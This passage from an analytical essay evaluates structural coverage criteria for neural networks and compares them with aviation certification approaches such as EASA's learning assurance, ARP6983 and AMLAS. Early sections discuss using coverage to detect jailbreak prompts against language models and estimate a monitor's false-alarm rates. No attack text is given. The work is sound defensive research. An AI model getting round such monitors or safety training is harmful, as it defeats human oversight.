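*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports one of the more encouraging findings, for networks that produce text. The researchers used the increase in coverage to try to tell 500 *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training, from 500 rewordings of ordinary queries. They were right 84.6%, 90.6% and 83.6% of the time for three models.

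Jailbreak prompts often look very different from ordinary questions, so the coverage measure may have detected unusual text rather than text that makes the model fail. A better test would compare successful jailbreaks with equally unusual prompts that don't make the model fail.

### What studies from 2026 add

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this, testing seven coverage measures on several language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. They then sorted the altered texts into those that changed the model's answer and those that didn't, and measured how much coverage each group added to that of the original 5,000.

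Texts that caused errors added barely more coverage than harmless ones, though they should add noticeably more if coverage detects errors. For models of the type that includes Llama-2, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. Across all the measures and types of model, the average difference was a fraction of a percentage point. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text of any kind. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage may contain some information about errors, but too little to be much use.

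Neuron coverage also saturated quickly, as it had for image networks. In BERT, an older Google language model, the original texts alone activated 100% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so further tests could hardly raise coverage.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the generation of tests. They altered 1,000 texts repeatedly until they had 10,000 variants, and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for more changes. These are the results for classification:

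| Guidance | Variants that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage found 15 more failures than chance. The three measures together found 456 more, but measuring them took about 265 seconds. Generating about 2,900 extra variants by random changes would produce another 456 failures and might take less time. For tasks such as translation and summarising, measuring all three took more than two hours.

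The measures did better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets built from slight variations on a few of them, and most measures ranked the sets in the expected order in just over three quarters of the classification results. The measures also gave tests drawn from two categories a higher score than the same number drawn from one in 30 of 33 cases.

Kim and colleagues give a reason for caution about the first of these results. Its design came from an earlier study of image networks, which assumed that 10,000 different images must be more diverse than 10,000 altered copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues found that sets built from 100 randomly chosen images could produce nearly the same pattern of neuron activity as the full set. The diversity of a test set therefore depends on whether it is judged by the images or by the neuron activity they produce.

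Their main target was the measure that the earlier study had introduced, *neural coverage*. It has no threshold to choose. For each layer, it adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how much they vary together. If ς(i, j) is the covariance between neurons i and j in a layer of m neurons, the score for that layer is:

neural coverage of a layer = (1/m²) × the sum of |ς(i, j)| over all i and j

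The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores, and adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Ren and colleagues found the same effect in language models, where adding texts that caused errors lowered the score in every case.

The inventors responded by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first, and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing, and a regulator couldn't use it as aviation uses MC/DC.

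Kim and colleagues also challenged the idea that coverage and fault finding should be correlated, since a few tests of rare cases may find many faults while covering little. They created 101 faulty versions of an image network by imitating mistakes that developers make. The standard test images exposed 44 of these versions. Slightly altered images that didn't change the original network's answers exposed 46, although the earlier study had assumed that such images made a weaker test set.

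These findings may not apply to the strongest language models of 2026. Researchers need access to a model's neurons to measure coverage, so Ren and colleagues used models that anyone can download. The largest had about seven billion weights and dated from 2023. Coverage is harder to measure in larger models, and *RACC* (2026) describes the existing criteria as impractical for large language models because they require too much computing. It proposes measuring coverage along safety-related directions in a model's internal representations instead of neuron by neuron.

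Measuring coverage for language models also involves choices that don't arise for image networks. Language models process text in small pieces, and a neuron's output differs from one piece to the next. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which could hide a spike at one word. Another team could reasonably use the highest value instead and get a different coverage figure, much as toolmakers get different figures for MC/DC when they disagree about what counts as a decision.

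### What carries over from aviation

Usman and colleagues expect that measures resembling established ones are more likely to be used to certify safety-critical networks. Regulators and companies will probably find such measures familiar, but that is a poor reason to rely on them.

Nobody has shown directly how much safety MC/DC adds to aircraft software. People trust it partly because the tests come from requirements, developers explain every gap in coverage, and the software has a good safety record. Neuron-based criteria also lack direct proof, and they don't have this support. A network's requirements aren't detailed enough to explain a gap, and the safety record of conventional software is not evidence about networks.

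Under the right conditions, MC/DC also guarantees that tests will catch certain mistakes, such as a stray "not". Neuron coverage offers no similar guarantee, because a neuron may exceed its threshold harmlessly on one image and contribute to a mistake on another.

Structural coverage might still work for neural networks. Most of the experiments used adversarial examples, and Kim and colleagues point out that researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults to test the measures on. Coverage might predict other kinds of failure better. Ashmore and Banks's argument depends most on the lack of a reliable link between parts of a network and particular behaviours, so it would weaken if researchers learned to make that link. But a company that wants a regulator to accept a coverage measure should have to produce evidence that it works for networks, rather than rely on MC/DC's reputation.

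### Other uses for the measures

Ashmore, who helped devise the MC/DC-inspired criteria in 2018, still thought in 2021 that coverage measures for networks were valuable. He and Banks suggested using them to decide whether to collect more training data, compare the training data with the data for independent checks, generate extra training examples, choose between networks that perform equally well, and monitor a network in service.

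Selecting data is the most promising of these, because it relies on the measures' ability to detect variety, which Ren and colleagues found to be their main strength. If a company can afford to label only 1,000 of its 100,000 images, coverage might help it avoid choosing near-duplicates. The company could test this cheaply by training one network on images chosen by coverage and another on images chosen at random, then comparing their errors.

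Using coverage to compare datasets is also reasonable. If the images for the final checks activate neurons that the training images never did, the two sets differ in a way that affects the network, and engineers should find out why. It is harder to see why they should prefer the network with higher coverage when two perform equally well, since the difference might only reflect how many surplus neurons each network has.

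Coverage could be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't measure the quality of tests. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever many neurons go outside the range they had in training, since this suggests that the input is unlike the training data. False alarms could be a serious problem, though. In the jailbreak experiment, the measure detected 97.8% of the attacks on Llama-2, but its overall accuracy of 90.6% implies that it also flagged about 17% of the harmless queries. If one query in a thousand were an attack, a monitor with those error rates would raise about 167 false alarms for every real one.

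## What aviation proposes for machine learning instead of structural coverage

Aviation regulators and manufacturers mostly want to judge a neural network by its data and results rather than by how much of its structure the tests exercise. Under their proposals, a company would describe the conditions in which the network has to work, show that its data cover them, and measure how often the network is wrong. This makes more sense than counting the neurons that tests activate, because it bears directly on what the network will do in flight. But someone still has to decide how much data is enough and how many errors are tolerable, and so far there is little evidence to base those decisions on.

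### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA described its approach, *learning assurance*, in a 2024 concept paper called *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work alongside them. These levels are different from software levels. The paper covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The process would go roughly like this:

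1. The team defines the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network has to work. It lists parameters such as altitude, time of day, weather and camera blur, gives each a range, and asks experts to review the list.
2. It collects three separate sets of labelled images. It trains the network on one, uses another to choose between versions, and keeps the third for the final test.
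3. It checks that the images are *complete*, meaning that they cover all the conditions, and *representative*, meaning that they contain the conditions in the right proportions.
4. It trains the network and estimates how much worse the network might do on new images.
5. It tests whether small changes to an image alter the answer. It also tries difficult weather, images from outside the operating conditions, and images designed to fool the network.
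6. It confirms that the tests cover every requirement and every pair of operating parameters.
7. It turns the network into aircraft software and checks that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour.

EASA expects DO-178C to apply to the software in the last step, so the company would still measure structural coverage if the software level required it. One image may be enough to achieve that coverage, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the other steps.

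EASA specifies what to measure but usually not what result is good enough. The company sets and documents the acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness. This keeps unexplained numbers out of the guidance, but two companies could choose different thresholds for the same function, and a regulator who thought one was too lenient would need some evidence to support that judgment.

### Whether the data cover the conditions

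One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the images in each. This works well for two or three parameters. With 20 parameters, each divided into ten ranges, there are 10²⁰ boxes, and nearly all will be empty however many images the company collects. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls providing evidence of completeness in such cases a significant engineering hurdle. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, so the new criteria rely on expert judgement much as the old ones did.

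The list of parameters may also omit something important. EASA points out that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. A network might mistake a long greenhouse for a runway, but if no parameter describes greenhouses, the data could look complete without containing one. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operating conditions from recorded data instead. That can reveal regions with little data, but if the recordings contain no greenhouses, the derived conditions probably won't include them either.

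Representativeness is easier to measure, but choosing a threshold is hard. EASA mentions several standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, which checks whether data fit an expected distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this test unsuitable for large data sets. The test becomes more sensitive as the data grow. Suppose half of all approaches should be at night, but 50.5% of those in the data are. The test would not flag this mismatch in 1,000 images, but it would firmly reject a data set of a million, even though the mismatch is the same size and hardly matters.

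Stefani and colleagues prefer measures of how large the mismatch is. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the share of condition x that the data should contain, and Q(x) is the share they do contain, then:

divergence = the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)) over all conditions

A perfect match scores 0. EASA sets no threshold, so the paper proposes its own: a score below 0.05 is "excellent", 0.05 to 0.15 is "good", and 0.5 or more is a fail.

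These grades can be surprisingly generous. If 20% of approaches are at night but only 10% of the images are, the divergence is about 0.044, which counts as excellent even though half the expected night images are missing. If 1% of approaches are in fog and there are no fog images at all, the divergence is about 0.08, which counts as good. (The formula would normally give infinity here, but Stefani and colleagues replace an empty share with one in a million.)

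Their process then runs a separate completeness check, which should catch the missing fog. But they took the thresholds from common ways of interpreting such statistics, not from data on how often networks fail, so nobody can tell from the scores how many more errors to expect at 0.05 than at 0.01.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, but testing each condition separately could miss problems that arise only when conditions coincide. *Combinatorial coverage*, like MC/DC, is a compromise. It counts how many of the possible combinations of settings for any two parameters, or any three, appear in the tests.

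The US standards institute NIST uses this kind of count for ordinary software. With five parameters that have two values each, there are ten ways to choose a pair of parameters, and each pair has four settings. That makes 40 pairwise settings. Each test includes ten of them, and six well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 40:

| Test | Time | Rain | Runway lights | Markings | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
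| 1 | Day | No | Off | Fresh | No |
| 2 | Night | No | Off | Worn | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Yes | Off | Fresh | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Yes | On | Fresh | No |
| 5 | Day | Yes | On | Worn | No |
| 6 | Day | No | On | Worn | Yes |

There are also ten ways to choose three parameters, and each choice has eight possible settings, which makes 80 three-way settings. The six tests cover 55 of them. They miss a rainy night with worn markings, for example, so a network that failed only in those conditions would pass every test.

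EASA's process calls for coverage of "all pairs" of operating parameters, but the objective includes no reason why pairs are enough. For ordinary software, there is some support for testing pairs, because the failures that NIST's researchers studied usually involved only one factor or a combination of two. That finding may not carry over to neural networks, whose mistakes can depend on details that no parameter describes.

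Much of the research on covering operating conditions doesn't address this problem. The studies that Stefani and colleagues review are mostly about measuring how fully a set of tests fills the space of possible conditions, or about filling it with fewer tests. They also show that the choice of measure matters. One measure draws a boundary around all the data, so new data inside the boundary doesn't raise coverage, while another can report coverage above 100%. A regulator would also want to know whether networks fail more often under conditions the tests don't cover.

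Covering a setting once is also much less informative for a network than for ordinary software, because a network that handles one image of a runway on a rainy night may fail on another. If the network makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen images of a setting, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate there is no higher than about 1%. Testing all 40 pairwise settings this way takes at least 1,200 images, since each image counts towards ten of them. The three-way settings take at least 2,400 images, and all 32 complete combinations take at least 9,600.

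In this small example, a company could probably test every combination. But 20 parameters of ten ranges each have 19,000 pairwise settings. Testing those would take at least 30,000 images, even if the company could spread them perfectly evenly, and testing the three-way settings would take at least 300,000. The number of images per setting matters as much as the choice between pairs and triples, so a regulator would need to specify both.

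### How well the network will do on new inputs

A network may do better on the images it trained on than on new ones. EASA asks companies for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on this difference that holds with a stated probability. One classic bound depends on the number of training examples, N, and a measure of the complexity of the type of network, d:

difference in error rate < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

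Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose d is one million, the company has a million training images, and δ is 5%. The bound is then about 83 percentage points, so a network that made no errors in training could get about 83% of new images wrong and still be within the bound. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 124 billion training images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of training data.

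A separate test set works much better. With about 18,400 test images, the company can be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, however complex the network is. This is among the criteria in EASA's process with the best mathematical support.

But the guarantee holds only if the test images are a random sample of those the network will receive in service, so the problem of representativeness remains. The team also can't keep improving the network until it passes the same test, because doing so would gradually fit the network to those images. EASA warns that changes made after the final test may require the company to collect a new test set.

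Stability thresholds can have a firmer basis, because engineers can measure how much noise a real camera produces and test the network with that much. Robustness is harder to establish. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no small change to a particular image will alter the network's answer, but EASA notes that these methods seem limited to such local checks. A proof about one image doesn't show that the network will recognise a runway in another.

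Where doubts remain, EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup if the output looks wrong. A backup may improve safety more than a slightly better coverage score, if the monitor can recognise a wrong answer.

### Which demands rise with the danger

The software level determines how strictly EASA applies each objective. A company may have to meet the objective and have someone independent check it, meet it without that check, or choose whether to meet it. EASA also expects stricter data requirements at higher levels. For example, a company might be allowed some overlap between training and test images for a low-risk function, but not for a higher-risk one. Networks that learn from unlabelled data may initially be used only at Level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to provide for them.

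The most important restriction is that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in Level A or Level B software. The new process therefore replaces only the weakest coverage requirement, statement coverage at Level C, and there is no agreed replacement for MC/DC at Level A. This caution is easier to justify than any particular threshold, because so little is known about the new criteria.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, but this will be hard to check without knowing how much safety each requirement adds. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will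 apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds networks that learn by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). The guidance is therefore expanding before anyone has much service experience with the simpler systems.

### The joint industry standard

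The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Manufacturers hope that American and European regulators will accept the same evidence under it, as they do under DO-178C for ordinary software.

The committee first worked out why the existing standards weren't enough, and published the results in 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarises the main gap, which is that a training algorithm rather than a person produces the network's detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is supposed to do.

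The 2025 draft fills this gap by adding a layer of work between designing the aircraft system and writing code. It treats the trained network and the software that prepares its data as a single unit, the *machine learning constituent*. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the main steps in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The team writes requirements for the constituent and sets quality criteria for the data. It then collects and prepares the data, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and trains the network. It must verify both the data sets and the network, then show that the network still performs as well once it is part of the aircraft system. DO-178C continues to apply unchanged to the code.

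The draft has nearly the same limits as EASA's guidance. It covers networks trained in advance on labelled data, and only up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This description is a sensible starting point, but it makes the choice of thresholds even more important.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished network. Fenton and Neil made a similar complaint about software standards in the 1990s. The FAA would rather see requirements for properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input does. An outsider could measure these properties, so they are easier to test against experience than a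 rule about process. The FAA would still have to decide what values to accept.

The draft received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee then planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. Before the committee's meeting on 7 December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. If they include the reasons for the objectives, companies will again receive the rules before the explanation, but they will wait months rather than the 19 years they waited with DO-178B.

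### Asking companies to justify each measure

A regulator could ask each company to argue that its own criteria are good enough, instead of setting the same criteria for everyone. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for doing this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which applies the idea of a safety case to a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources that the SAE and EUROCAE committee considered.

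AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument for why it is sufficient. For example, they must set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and justify them using the safety requirements.

A company using AMLAS for the runway network would have to explain why it is enough for its images to cover all pairs of conditions, not just report that they do. It might show that in thousands of trial approaches, hardly any errors needed three conditions to coincide. If it had no such data, the regulator could see the gap in the argument. This is an advantage over a fixed criterion, which a company can meet without anybody asking whether the criterion works.

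The method is expensive because each company has to build its own argument, and the regulator has to employ people who know enough about machine learning to find the flaws. A company could also follow the method's structure but fill it with weak reasons, such as "this is standard industry practice". The Nimrod safety case showed how badly such an argument can go wrong when its writers already believe the system is safe.

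EASA already recommends that companies decide how to select and verify their methods for checking representativeness before using them, so that they don't justify a convenient choice afterwards. The same safeguard would be useful for thresholds. A company that has promised an error rate below 1% can't easily argue, after measuring 2%, that 2% was always acceptable.

A regulator could also combine fixed criteria with arguments by setting a minimum, such as pairwise coverage with at least 300 images per setting, and asking companies to justify anything they do beyond or instead of it. But neither can provide the missing evidence about which measures predict failures.

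### What the first approved systems could teach

The first systems to reach service could supply some of those facts. Collins Aerospace has developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network instead of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. It is Level D software, and the pilot decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA has agreed on what evidence the company must provide to get it approved.

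This is a sensible first case, but an easy one, because the company can run the conventional algorithm on as many inputs as it likes and compare the answers. That gives it a nearly ideal test oracle. No such algorithm exists for recognising runways, so success with the altitude function would give little reason to think that the same evidence is enough for a vision system.

EASA's guidance would require companies to decide what data to record in service, set target values, and monitor events for signs of trouble. To assess the criteria as well as the product, companies would need to record a few more things:

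- the operating conditions for a random sample of uses, including those where nothing went wrong
- the network's answer and the correct one, which for a runway might come from the aircraft's recorded position
- how many training and test examples the company had for those conditions
- the error rate, coverage and robustness scores that the company reported before approval
- every change to the network, so that researchers don't mix results from different versions

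Low-risk systems suit this well because they can make mistakes often enough for people to count them. If the runway network only advised the pilot and gave a wrong answer once in every 1,000 approaches, a fleet of 100 aircraft each making five approaches a day would produce about 180 errors a year. If a quarter of the approaches but half of the errors occurred in thinly covered conditions, the error rate there would be three times as high as elsewhere. Failures of Level A software are far too rare for this comparison.

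Such a result wouldn't prove that the lack of coverage caused the errors. Fog is rare in the data and also hard to see through, so a network might do badly in it however many fog images the company had. Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing two test sets of the same size, one chosen for pairwise coverage and one at random, to see which had exposed more of the problems that later appeared in service. They could repeat this for triples, for different numbers of images per setting, and for different divergence thresholds.

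All of this depends on companies sharing their records. The aviation industry never published the data that could have settled the argument about MC/DC, and companies still have the same reasons to keep such data secret. But regulators are in a stronger position this time, because they haven't yet fixed the criteria and every company needs their approval. They could make sharing anonymised data a condition of early approvals, and agree on what to record before the first systems enter service.
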